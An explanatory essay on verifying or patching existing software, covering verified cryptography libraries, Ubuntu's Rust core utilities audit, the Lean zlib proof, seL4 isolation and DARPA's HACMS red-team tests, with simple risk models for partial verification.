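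Of the 442 vulnerability records that Garrity linked to Anthropic, only two described flaws that attackers are known to have used. Many of the most dangerous findings may still be secret, and some attacks go unnoticed, but such a low count makes it unlikely that attackers have exploited these flaws widely so far.

It is harder to say whether the supply of flaws is running out. Stenberg complains that AI models can try an almost infinite number of combinations of curl's options. The number of mistakes is still finite, since one faulty line can cause trouble in thousands of combinations, but reports can keep coming long after the important mistakes have gone. The curl release announced in September on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), fixed nine more vulnerabilities, and the November scan found five. All five were of low severity, but this is only weak evidence that serious flaws are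 becoming rare, because more than 90% of the reports curl received over the last few years were also below high severity.

At radare2, however, pancake had fixed everything that an OpenAI scanning programme found early in 2026, and a few months later Anthropic's scan still found 372 flaws. A clean scan may therefore mean only that one model can find nothing more.

Comparing two independent scans would give a better estimate. Suppose one scan finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The second scan found 40% of the flaws that the first did, so it probably found about 40% of all of them, which implies a total of 200. The two scans together found 140, leaving about 60 undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both models find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, as models with similar training might. Anthropic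 could publish the overlap between its models' findings for each project, which would measure progress better than the number of candidates does.

Galois's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. Patching is likely to work for a program like Firefox, which has many paid developers and delivers frequent updates to its users. It also suits old code that rarely changes, since *n* is close to zero and every correct fix lowers the total. It works badly for a project with one overworked volunteer, for a program that AI is expanding quickly, and for machines that cannot receive updates.

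Proof and patching also reduce different terms in the formula. Faster patching shortens *λ*, the time a flaw lasts. A memory-safe language, or a proof that engineers renew after every change, brings *n* close to zero for the kinds of flaw it covers. Halving either *λ* or *n* halves the total, so an owner can use both approaches. Galois itself proposes proofs for critical components such as memory isolation and access control, and the rest of a large program would still need patches.

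## Replacing one component while keeping its interface

The owner of a program can have one critical part verified without changing the rest. Engineers write a verified version of a single library and keep its interface, meaning the names, inputs and outputs of the functions that other programs call. Those programs need no changes, and users receive the new library in an ordinary update. This method has put more verified code into ordinary products, including Firefox, Python, Windows and the Linux kernel, than any other.

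The method works because it keeps the cost of replacement, *R*, low. Suppose that *N* programs call a library, that installing and testing the new version costs *T*, that a share *p* of the programs break, and that repairing each one costs *f*. Then

*R* = *T* + *Npf*.

In an invented example, 10,000 programs use a library, installing and testing a replacement takes 100 days, and repairing each broken program takes 3 days. A replacement with a new interface breaks every program and takes 30,100 days of work. One that keeps the interface and breaks 1% of programs takes 400 days. Doubling the number of programs adds 30,000 days in the first case but only 300 in the second. With the interface kept, the work still grows with use, as the timing argument assumes, but slowly enough that a library verified late may still be worth installing. This holds only if *p*, the share of programs that break,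 stays small.

### What product teams require

The fullest account of how verified components reach products comes from Project Everest. Microsoft Research began the project in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University to replace the software behind HTTPS, the encrypted connections that websites use. *Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025) describes what the project's customers asked for.

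The first requirement was a matching interface, which took more work than the team expected. A standard specifies the messages that computers exchange, but usually not the functions a library must offer, so two libraries for the same standard can have different interfaces. The team's code also assumed that requests for memory would succeed, but Python's developers needed it to handle running out of memory, so the team had to revise both the code and the proofs.

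Unverified callers can also violate a proof's assumptions, such as a maximum message length. A verified caller would need a proof that it stays within the limit, but an ordinary C program can exceed it. The team therefore turned many such assumptions into checks that run on every call.

The new component must also be about as fast as the old one. In 2017, *HACL* reported that the project's HACL library, written in C, was as fast as the fastest C code in OpenSSL but took 1.1 to 5.7 times as long as the best hand-written assembly. For AES-GCM, which protects most web traffic, the team's verified assembly was still 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. The team eventually copied OpenSSL's design and proved it correct. One member spent two days convinced that OpenSSL's code was wrong in a rare case, then found a proof that it was right.

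Product teams also want to build their software without proof tools. Engineers write HACL* in F*, a language for programs and proofs, and the KaRaMeL compiler turns it into readable C. Mozilla could copy the few files it wanted into Firefox's encryption library, and its programmers could maintain them by hand in an emergency, though the proof would no longer apply to the changed code. Cryspen (2025), a company that verifies cryptography, also compiles its verified Rust into C, because many widely used encryption libraries need C.

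Somebody still has to maintain the proofs. F* changed so quickly that the team kept HACL* on an old version for a time, and updating it took nearly a year. Even renaming a variable can occasionally make the automatic prover fail on a theorem it used to prove. AI agents should reduce this work, as they did for the xv6 kernel. CPython, the standard version of Python, has a script for fetching new versions of HACL*. Its developers are told never to edit the files by hand, because the proof would then no longer describe the code they ship.

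The project did less well with its largest component, a replacement for all of TLS, the protocol that sets up and protects encrypted connections. Microsoft temporarily used the team's version in a new networking library, then switched to its own established TLS implementation once that supported the latest standard. The team never finished the machine-checked proof for the part that sets up a connection. Brzuska and colleagues concluded that large components need too much integration work, even when designed as drop-in replacements, and may still lack something users need.

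### Verified components in use

| Component | Where it runs | What engineers proved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Firefox, Python | Correct results, memory safety, no use of secrets that would affect timing | "Sizeable" gain for one Python function |
| Fiat-Crypto | Google's BoringSSL | Arithmetic inside encryption functions | Slower than HACL* in one comparison |
| EverParse | Microsoft's Hyper-V | Parsers accept the specified formats safely | Within a 2% limit on lost throughput |
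| ML-KEM code | Amazon's AWS-LC | Correct results | 2.08 to 2.78 times faster on Amazon's processors |
| SampCert | Amazon's data-sharing service | Random noise follows the intended distribution | Over twice as fast as a rival library in one test |

Firefox now takes about 17 cryptographic algorithms from HACL*. The proof shows that each function returns what its specification requires for every permitted input. It also covers timing leaks like the one in de Moura's example, where encryption takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. The programmer marks numbers as secret or public, and F* rejects any code that divides by a secret number, branches on one or uses one as a position in an array. This removes the basic timing leaks, but not those that arise when modern processors predict which instruction comes next.

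Python adopted HACL* after a security flaw in 2022. The functions it adopted calculate hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and a caller may supply the data in pieces of any size. The hash function SHA-256, for example, works on blocks of 64 bytes. If a caller supplies 10 bytes and then 100, the library must process one block and store the other 46 bytes. Code that does this had caused many bugs in well-known software, and a proof of the hash calculation alone would have missed them. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) describes how engineers proved this code correct.

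CPython's *Replace SHA2-224 & 256 with verified code from HACL* reports the speed gain but also shows that Python uses this code only when OpenSSL's version is unavailable. Many Python installations therefore contain verified code that they seldom run. In October 2025, CPython had to update HACL* to fix a memory leak. A proof of memory safety does not rule out leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished using.

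Fiat-Crypto's proof covers a smaller piece, which slides from the OpenSSL Conference list as field arithmetic. Here that means adding and multiplying very large numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime. The proof does not cover whether the rest of BoringSSL calls these operations in the right order.

EverParse generates parsers from a description of a message format. Since 2021, its parsers have checked the outer headers of every network message that enters or leaves the virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. About 5,000 lines of description produce 30,000 lines of C. Microsoft also required a proof that the parser never reads the same part of a message twice. Without that guarantee, an attacker who shares the memory could supply a length of 20, wait for the parser to check it, and change it to 60 before the parser copies the data.

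These formats had no written standard, so engineers had to work out more than a hundred of them from the old code, a process they call "specification archaeology". They then ran the old and new parsers on the same messages and compared the results. Brzuska and colleagues, who developed the new parsers themselves, report that these had run without incident as of June 2025. The absence of incidents is weaker evidence than the proof, but it suggests that the new parsers rejected few messages that customers needed.

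Amazon's verified code for ML-KEM, a way of agreeing on encryption keys that should resist quantum computers, shows that verified code need not be slower. The table shows the speed gains that Kostic, Becker and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*. Proofs let engineers attempt optimisations that would otherwise be too risky. As an example of the risk, Positive Technologies' *Apple has published the formal verification results for its implementations* reports that engineers from Apple and Galois, while verifying optimised code for digital signatures, found a missing step that ordinary testing had not detected.

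The proofs for Cedar are less directly connected to the software customers run. Cedar decides whether a user may perform an action in a cloud application, and de Moura lists it among Lean's industrial uses. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, for example that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one that permits it. Customers run a separate Rust program, which the engineers compare with the model on large numbers of random requests. This comparison would miss a mistake in the Rust code that none of those requests triggers.

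### SymCrypt and proofs about engineers' own code

Most of Project Everest's customers received C code that a tool had generated. Microsoft now wants its programmers to write ordinary Rust, and wants other people or AI agents to prove that code correct. It is applying this method to SymCrypt, the encryption library in Windows and Azure.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the work as of July 2026. Engineers first write the official standard in Lean, following its wording closely enough for a reviewer to compare the two line by line. They run this specification on the standard's published examples to catch copying mistakes. A tool called Aeneas then translates the Rust program into Lean. Agents write a proof that the translated program gives the same result as the specification for every valid input, and Lean checks the proof.

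Microsoft has complete proofs for its Rust versions of ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3, and both were running in preview versions of Windows in July. Microsoft was still moving the verified code into the production versions of Windows and Linux, and it planned to verify AES-GCM and two other algorithms next. The guarantee depends on Aeneas, the Rust compiler and short hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions being correct. Microsoft gives its programmers a web page for each function that lists what the proof assumes, so they can notice a theorem that is too weak.

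Because the proof is separate from the program, programmers can keep optimising the code while agents repair the proofs. In June 2026, Lean quoted a SymCrypt team member as saying they were verifying code faster than they could write it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies a similar method to other production cryptography using two commercial AI provers, so the method does not depend on Microsoft's own staff.

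### Ubuntu's Rust tools

Cryptographic functions are unusually easy to replace because a public standard specifies exactly which bytes they must output for each input. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, attempted a harder replacement in October 2025. Version 25.10 replaced the GNU core utilities, the small programs that copy, move and delete files, with Rust versions from a project called uutils. The Rust versions are memory-safe but not verified. Ubuntu chose them partly because uutils aims for complete compatibility with the GNU tools.

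The security firm Zellic then audited the new tools in two rounds. The first round produced 73 findings, seven of them critical (Coopersmith 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*). The two rounds produced 113 findings in total, and developers have fixed the vast majority, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, describes the 44 findings that received public vulnerability numbers.

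| Tool | What the GNU version does | What the Rust version did |
|---|---|---|
| `chmod -R`, which changes permissions for a whole folder | Reports failure if any file fails | Reported success if the last file succeeded |
| `comm`, which compares files | Preserves every byte | Replaced bytes that are not valid in UTF-8, the standard text encoding |
| `kill -1` | Reads 1 as a signal number and reports that no process was named | Tried to stop every process the user could reach |
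| `mktemp`, with an empty setting for the temporary folder | Uses the standard temporary folder | Used the current folder, which other people might be able to read |
| `mv`, moving files between disks | Keeps the original owner | Made the person running the command the owner |

Rust's safety checks don't prevent any of these faults, and its normal type for text probably contributed to some of them. That type accepts only valid UTF-8, while Linux allows almost any bytes in a file name. The name of an old file called "café" may store the "é" as a single byte that is not valid UTF-8. The GNU tools never interpret the byte, so they handle the file correctly. The Rust version of `sort` crashed when a list of files contained such a name, and the Rust version of `ln`, which creates links, rejected one.

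Many of the other flaws were races, in which an attacker changes a file between two steps of a command. The Rust version of `mkfifo`, for example, created a file and then set its permissions in a separate step that referred to it by name. Between those steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link to another file, and the tool would then change that file's permissions. The Rust compiler guards against similar clashes inside one program, but it can't stop other programs from changing files.

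Because of these races, Ubuntu went back to the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` for version 26.04, which it will support for years. Funk found three other flaws still present in a fully updated copy of 26.04 on 1 May 2026. He contributes to the GNU tools and concedes that he may overestimate how much these flaws matter. On 29 May, *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that Ubuntu was switching back to the Rust tools in version 26.10 to expose remaining problems. Five commands still came from GNU.

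The GNU developers had fixed many of these problems over decades, and the uutils programmers lost that experience by starting afresh. A reader of the Linux news site LWN (2025) argued that translating the GNU code would have avoided new bugs, but that the uutils programmers did not want to accept GNU's licence terms. Translation would probably have preserved the order of steps in `mkfifo`, for instance, even if the translator did not know why it mattered.

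A proof would have caught some of these faults. Any reasonable specification of `chmod` would define when the command must report failure. But someone writing a specification might easily forget the case where the temporary folder is set to an empty value. To rule out the races, the specification would also have to cover other programs changing files at any moment. By Hyrum's law, some users will depend on each of these details, so a verified `mv` that met an incomplete specification could still break their scripts.

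Comparing the old and new tools on the same inputs, as the EverParse engineers did, helps to find such gaps. The comparison is harder here because the result depends on the disk, the user's permissions and what other programs are doing, as well as on the command. That may be why verified replacements appeared first in cryptography and parsers.

Ubuntu also made the change easy to undo. The old and new tools come in interchangeable packages, according to Ubuntu's *Migration to rust-coreutils in 25.10*, so an owner whose scripts break can switch back. Being able to switch back makes *f*, the cost of each failure, much smaller, although it cannot restore a file that a faulty command has deleted.

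### What the zlib proof covers

The compression library zlib, de Moura's example of falling proof costs, is in countless programs and has long had a stable interface, so it looks like an ideal candidate for a verified replacement. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote it in Lean with little human help and proved a theorem about the result. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the theorem, which in ordinary notation is

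decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*

for all data *d* shorter than one gigabyte and every compression level *k*. The size limit came from the way the agents built the proof. By June, Lean had a version in which the caller chooses the largest permitted output, and the theorem holds for any data up to that size.

The theorem guarantees that nobody loses data by compressing and then decompressing it with this program, but on its own it guarantees little else. It would still be true if compress(*d*, *k*) returned *d* and decompress returned its input unchanged, although that program would never compress anything and could not decompress files from other programs. The real code is clearly not like this, because it passes zlib's tests and the agents also proved results about its individual steps, but an owner could not learn this from the main theorem alone.

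The theorem is also limited to data that this program has compressed, but an attacker can send any bytes. Given malformed input, the program could return an error, return the wrong data or use up all the computer's memory without violating the theorem.

It also does not cover speed. When de Moura described the project, the agents had produced a clear, simple version, and a faster one was in progress. The agents would then have to prove that the two versions always give the same results.

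The C interface is another obstacle. Existing programs often pass data to zlib in pieces, and the library keeps track of its position between calls, but the functions in the theorem take all the data at once. A replacement would need a layer that stores unfinished pieces, like the one that caused so many bugs in hash functions.

A February 2026 audit of the ordinary C version of zlib found flaws in code that the theorem does not cover. James (2026), in *zlib security audit by 7asecurity*, lists the flaws, and 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* identifies five as vulnerabilities. They were in functions that write formatted text to compressed files, combine checksums and copy the library's internal state, and in the way several threads share a table. Another serious flaw in the file-writing functions followed in September, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-85091* (2026). It affected the same release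 in which the audit was announced. Engineers who put a verified core inside a hand-written C layer could make several of these mistakes again.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the most direct test of the Lean version. In April 2026, its author removed the proofs and documentation so that Anthropic's Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but found two bugs in the parts around it.

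One bug was in code that the agents had not verified, the code that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and the program requested that much memory without checking the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests *n* + 24 and uses the extra space for its own records. The computer holds this sum in 64 bits, so any total above 2⁶⁴ − 1 starts again from zero. If a file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is

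(2⁶⁴ − 1 + 24) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, then lets the program read far more into them. The proof does not rule out this kind of memory error because the runtime is part of its trusted computing base. When the author described the bug, it affected every version of Lean 4 to date, and a fix was awaiting approval.

Faults like these also occur around other verified code. Brzuska and colleagues found six bugs in KaRaMeL that neither its own checks nor the C compiler had caught, and 26 in F* that could have let it accept a false proof. Most of the F* bugs arose only in programs that few people would write. The proofs still have value, since the proved part of the Lean version withstood a very heavy attack, but these bugs mean that owners should keep fuzzing verified programs, especially where proved code meets unproved code.

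A program that switched to the Lean version would also have to trust Lean's runtime, whereas HACL* is distributed as C and needs no new runtime. Amazon's SampCert avoids Lean's compiler by using a special tool to extract the finished code from Lean, though its engineers must trust that tool. Engineers could also translate zlib's C into Rust, keep the C interface and prove the result correct, as Microsoft is doing with SymCrypt. Existing programs would have to change only if they depended on behaviour that the translation had lost.

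## How much protection comes from verifying only part of a system

A verified library protects its users from flaws in that library, but the programs that call it may contain many others. How much safer the whole system becomes depends on what an attacker can do after breaking into an unverified part.

### Two models of partial protection

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described goods whose quality depends on the smallest contribution anyone makes. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the idea to computer systems, using the example of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

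Suppose a system has *n* parts, and each has a probability *p* of containing a flaw that attackers can exploit. If the parts are independent and one flaw anywhere is enough for serious harm, the risk of harm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system has 20 parts and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the risk that at least one fails is about 64%. Perfecting ten of the parts still leaves a risk of about 40%. Perfecting the first part lowers the risk by only 1.9 percentage points, while perfecting the last lowers it by 5, so an owner who can afford only a few proofs gets the smallest reduction in risk from each.

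In the chokepoint model, an attacker who has broken into a part must also escape from a verified isolation layer before doing serious harm. If the layer fails with probability *e*, the risk is

*e*[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

If *e* is 1%, the risk falls from 64% to about 0.6%, even though all 20 parts are as flawed as before. But some parts can't be isolated this way because they do the dangerous work themselves. If three of the 20 parts control an aircraft's flight, a flaw in any of them can cause a crash even if the isolation holds.

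| What engineers verify | Risk of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| Ten of the 20 parts | 40% |
| An isolation layer around 17 parts, but not the three critical parts | 15% |
| The isolation layer and the three critical parts | 0.6% |

The chokepoint model also holds up better if AI makes attackers more capable. If the chance of an exploitable flaw rises from 5% to 20% per part, perfecting ten of the 20 parts leaves a risk of 89%. With an isolation layer around all 20, the risk stays at about 1%, provided AI doesn't find ways through the layer.

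These results depend heavily on failures being independent. If all 20 parts contain the same faulty library and always fail together, the original risk is 5%, and perfecting ten parts doesn't reduce it. The layer's failures may also be linked to those of the parts, since an attacker skilled enough to break into a part is more likely than average to escape the layer. If one in ten such attackers escapes, the risk is 6.4%, ten times the original estimate.

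The most important assumption is that no path bypasses the layer. If there is a 10% chance that one does, perhaps through a forgotten maintenance port, the risk rises from 0.6% to about 7%, and a perfect layer would lower it only to 6.4%. The owner would then do better to spend money looking for such a path than improving the proof.

Incentives to pay also differ between the two models. In Varian's weakest-link model, a supplier gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful one. An isolation layer is closer to what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts. One owner can install it without waiting for 20 suppliers, but Hirshleifer shows that voluntary contributions fall further short of the efficient level for such goods. Governments have paid for much of the work on seL4, the verified microkernel. According to Proofcraft (2026), a company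 that maintains seL4's proofs, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the latest security proof, which covers 64-bit Arm processors.

### How seL4 contains an unverified program

Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain the method with a drone in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The drone's main computer runs both an ordinary copy of Linux, which handles a camera and Wi-Fi, and software that passes commands to the flight controls. Nobody has verified Linux or the programs on it, and they probably contain flaws.

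A program on seL4 can affect things outside itself only through capabilities. A capability refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with that object. The kernel stores the capabilities, so programs cannot forge them. Linux has capabilities for its own memory, its devices and a channel to the component that checks commands, but none for the flight software's memory.

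The processor enforces the same limits. It translates every memory address Linux uses according to tables that seL4 controls, and those tables don't include other components' memory. Devices such as cameras can sometimes write to memory without going through the processor, so a separate hardware unit can restrict them too. An attacker with full control of Linux can therefore change anything inside Linux but cannot reach the flight software.

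The seL4 proofs show that in a suitably configured system, no program can gain more authority than the access policy gives it, change data the policy doesn't let it change, or learn about another program without permission. They don't guarantee that the policy is right. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistaken entry could give Linux access to the flight controls even though every theorem about the kernel still holds.

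To avoid such mistakes, engineers describe the components and their connections at a high level, and a tool called CAmkES generates the detailed settings and a proof that they match the description. Another program applies these settings at start-up. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the proof for that program covered a precise model of it but not its code.

Some limits on the proofs have eased. Until 2026, the confidentiality proof required a timetable for sharing the processor that developers could not change while the system ran. Proofcraft has now verified a version that can switch between timetables, for example to give Linux longer turns while it starts. In June 2026 it also proved the correctness of a version for systems in which critical and less critical programs share a processor, as in cars, but so far only for RISC-V processors.

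### What DARPA's red team could and could not do

The main evidence that isolation works outside the laboratory comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA launched in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers secured a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly itself. A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before the work began and after each 18-month phase.

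| Stage | What the engineers had changed | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Six weeks, documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Most of the software | Six weeks and source code, wireless attacks only | No successful attack |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | seL4 separated Linux from critical software | The same, plus administrator access to Linux | Destroyed the quadcopter's camera software but could not affect flight |
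| Phase 3, helicopter | Added verified limits on where it could fly | Malware in the camera and from a maintenance worker | Could not make it leave its permitted area |

At the start, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator and took control. The team could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. In February 2017, the helicopter flew its planned course in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main computer. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, two test pilots were on board at the time and noticed no difference in how it flew.

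The quadcopter's first success is weak evidence about partial verification, because engineers had rewritten about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. The helicopter is better evidence because it was retrofitted. According to CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong*, the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter from the ground up but retrofitted the helicopter and two land vehicles, a small army robot and a heavy transporter.

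Even some of the critical software had no proof of correctness. Engineers wrote the helicopter's communications, encryption and mission-management code in Ivory, a language that guarantees memory safety. The network code was ordinary C, which was acceptable because an attacker who controlled it would see only encrypted messages and could not forge valid commands. The system therefore combined a fully verified kernel with several weaker kinds of assurance, chosen according to the damage each component could do.

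The before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had no security, so just checking who sent each command would have stopped the first attack. The test with administrator access isolates the kernel's contribution much better, because the attackers started inside the system and still failed to get out.

A few failed attacks cannot establish that an isolation layer fails only 1% of the time. Even after ten independent attacks have failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, and ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 failed attacks. Confidence in the layer has to come mainly from the proof, while attacks help to find mistaken assumptions. Hackers at the DEF CON convention also failed to take over the quadcopter in 2021, according to the seL4 project, but they did not have the AI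 models of 2026.

### Retrofitting an old system in four steps

Fisher and colleagues call this kind of improvement a "cyber-retrofit". Klein and colleagues, including seL4's co-designer Gernot Heiser, compare it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Their simplified account of the helicopter's main computer has four steps.

1. **Put the whole system in one virtual machine.** The old software runs on a simulated computer, with seL4 underneath. This adds no security by itself, because an attacker who breaks into any part can still reach the rest.
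2. **Split it into several virtual machines.** The camera software goes into one and communication with the ground into another. Engineers allow only the messages that the two need to exchange.
3. **Replace the critical parts.** Small programs that run directly on seL4 take over communications, encryption and mission management. The camera software stays in Linux.
4. **Assess the whole system.** Engineers work out what an attacker could do from each remaining weak part.

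Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal verification, did most of the work. They could keep the old camera software, and the kernel's proof already existed. Such a retrofit therefore avoids much of the replacement cost, *R*, though splitting and retesting the system still cost money.

The second step, splitting the system, is much harder if nobody understands the old program. Engineers might be able to put one of the 50-year-old tax systems into a virtual machine, but to split it they would need to know which parts depend on each other. AI models could help trace those connections. If they miss one, the program will probably stop working, which is inconvenient but easier to notice than a security hole. If engineers then allow every connection that might be necessary, they lose the benefit of splitting the system.

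### What isolation does not prevent

HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicles. A processor flaw that lets one program read or change another's memory would break seL4's isolation between programs even if seL4's code were entirely correct. Every machine with that processor would have the same flaw, so an attack that worked on one aircraft could work on a whole fleet of identical ones.

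Programs can also leak information through timing. If two programs share a cache, a small store of recently used data, one can measure how quickly its own data arrives and infer what the other has been doing. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover such leaks. Wallach notes that rewriting everything in safe Rust would not stop related attacks such as Spectre, which exploit processors' predictions.

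A timing leak on a drone doesn't let an attacker change anything directly, but if it reveals the encryption key, the attacker can send commands that the drone accepts as genuine. Stealing the key from the operator's office would have the same effect. HACMS researchers had proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on any properly authenticated command that reached it, so the proof guarantees that the attacker's commands work too. The limits on where the aircraft could fly still help, because they apply regardless of who sends the command.

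Wrong specifications and assumptions also leave gaps. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2011 test in which John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported 325 bugs in C compilers. The few in CompCert, the verified compiler, were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no case where the verified part produced wrong code. Attackers are therefore likely to have more success exploiting what a proof omits or assumes than what it covers, as with the Lean version of zlib.

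Isolation protects least when the harm happens entirely inside the unverified part. The red team destroyed the quadcopter's camera software, which did not affect flight but would have ruined a surveillance mission. Similarly, a hospital could isolate its records program so that an attacker who breaks into it cannot reach the drug pumps, but the attacker could still alter every record the program is allowed to change.

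Dividing the records among ten isolated copies of the program would limit the damage from one break-in to a tenth of the patients. But all ten copies would have the same flaws, so an attacker who could contact every copy could repeat the attack on each one. Isolation doesn't help with a tax system that calculates bills wrongly, because the program can do that damage without access to anything else. Klein and colleagues accept that their method suits only security properties that separating components can enforce, perhaps with help from a few small trusted parts.

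### Which parts to verify first

Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying the software that lets people build trustworthy systems from untrustworthy parts. Their candidates include isolation kernels, compilers, file systems, encryption and the sandboxes that confine code from the internet. A system's owner can choose in a similar way by estimating how much loss each proof would prevent and how much work it would take.

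Suppose that losing control of an aircraft does 1,000 units of harm and losing only its camera does 10. Linux and the camera software have a 50% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the other parts have a 5% chance each, and the isolation layer fails 1% of the time. The table is based on these invented figures and leaves out the small chance of several failures at once. The other three rows apply when the isolation layer is in place.

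| Part to verify | Lines of code | Expected loss avoided | Loss avoided per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation layer | 10,000 | 490 | 49 |
| Parser for incoming commands | 2,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Mission manager | 20,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Linux and camera software | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

The part with the most flaws comes last because the layer has made most of them much less dangerous. Without the layer, verifying Linux and the camera software would prevent a loss of 500, but it would require a proof covering a million lines of code. The advantage of verifying the layer is even greater in practice because owners can reuse seL4's proof.

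Parsers rank highly as candidates for verification because they are small and process untrusted input. DARPA's *Ushering in the new era of cyber resilience* (2025) attributes nearly 80% of publicly listed vulnerabilities to them. Wallach gives a similar figure, but only for hand-written parsers in C and C++, so DARPA's is best treated as a rough estimate. Even parsers for simple formats have vulnerabilities. Wallach used a language model to collect about 20 in programs that read JSON, a format far simpler than PDF.

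Removing 80% of the flaws removes less than 80% of the risk. If a program has 100 flaws and attackers have a 5% chance of finding each, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If verified parsers eliminate 80 of the flaws, the chance is still 64%.

But a parser can also protect the code behind it. If a later part of the program crashes when a date contains a letter, a parser that rejects such dates prevents outsiders from triggering the crash. HACMS researchers used this approach when they proved that the quadcopter would discard every malformed or unauthenticated message. An attacker then needed valid credentials and could use only a relatively small set of expected messages.

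A parser can be memory-safe and still cause harm, because other code makes security decisions based on its output. Suppose a payment message contains the amount twice, first as $10 and then as $10,000. If the program that approves payments reads the first amount and the program that sends the money reads the second, an attacker can get approval for $10 and receive $10,000. If both programs used the same verified parser, they would read the same amount, but the parser would reject the message only if its specification forbade repeated fields.

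Parsers are also a convenient place to start because tools such as EverParse can generate them. DARPA has funded several similar tools and says that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US National Archives already use tools from its programmes.

### The MQ-9 Reaper and the next tests

DARPA is now trying these methods on military systems in service. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes jointly funded projects of about 24 months each, meant to measure security, cost, time and the expertise required. The first concerns the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone made by General Atomics. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (June 2025) announced it and said the Navy, the Army and NASA would follow.

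The project could also show whether proof makes old systems easier to change. Testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and DARPA hopes that its tools will find problems earlier and produce evidence for safety and security approvals. If they do, *R* will fall along with the cost of proof. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a slightly higher initial investment would practically eliminate debugging (*US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*). That saving would be much larger than most projects have reported.

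The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles. This is a sensible start, but success with the Reaper would not show that the method works on a system whose owners resist it or no longer understand the code.

A related programme, the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator, funds smaller, 18-month projects and has a government red team attack each system before and after the work. In answers to bidders, DARPA (2025) indicated that projects could test the cost and performance of adding seL4 to an existing system. It expected the programme to start in December 2025 and the first attacks around March 2026, which would put final results in mid-2027. No results from either programme appear to be public yet.

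DARPA published a request for information in May (*RFI*, 2026) on ways to match different levels of assurance to a system's mission, cost and expected life.

The Accelerator's before-and-after attacks should provide better evidence about ordinary military software than HACMS did. But the red team uses a project's own verification tools to look for flaws, then uses them again to measure the improvement after engineers have removed flaws with the same tools. Any kind of flaw the tools can't detect will therefore be missed both times. DARPA reduces this problem by having the red team use ordinary commercial tools as well.

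The comparison also leaves out what AI patching could have achieved in the same 18 months. For a fairer test, DARPA could give two teams the same budget and have one retrofit a copy of the system while the other patches another copy. A red team that had seen neither version could then attack both.

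## Adding guarantees to AI systems already in use

Engineers could cut the drone's Linux system off from everything that mattered for flight, but a hospital can't isolate an AI assistant that thoroughly, because the assistant is useful only if it can read records, book appointments and send letters. Nobody can specify what a good answer from it would be, either. So a guarantee added after the hospital has installed the assistant must cover something narrower.

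| What the guarantee covers | What people must specify | What the proof shows | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neural network | A range of inputs and the permitted outputs | Every input in the range gives a permitted output | Competition problems on networks with up to 138 million parameters |
| The system's actions | Limits and a safe fallback | No command from the model can take the system past the limits | Collision avoidance on F-16 fighters, with human pilots in place of AI |
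| The code or plans it produces | What counts as a correct result | This particular result is correct | A version of zlib that AI agents wrote and partly verified |

### Proving properties of the network

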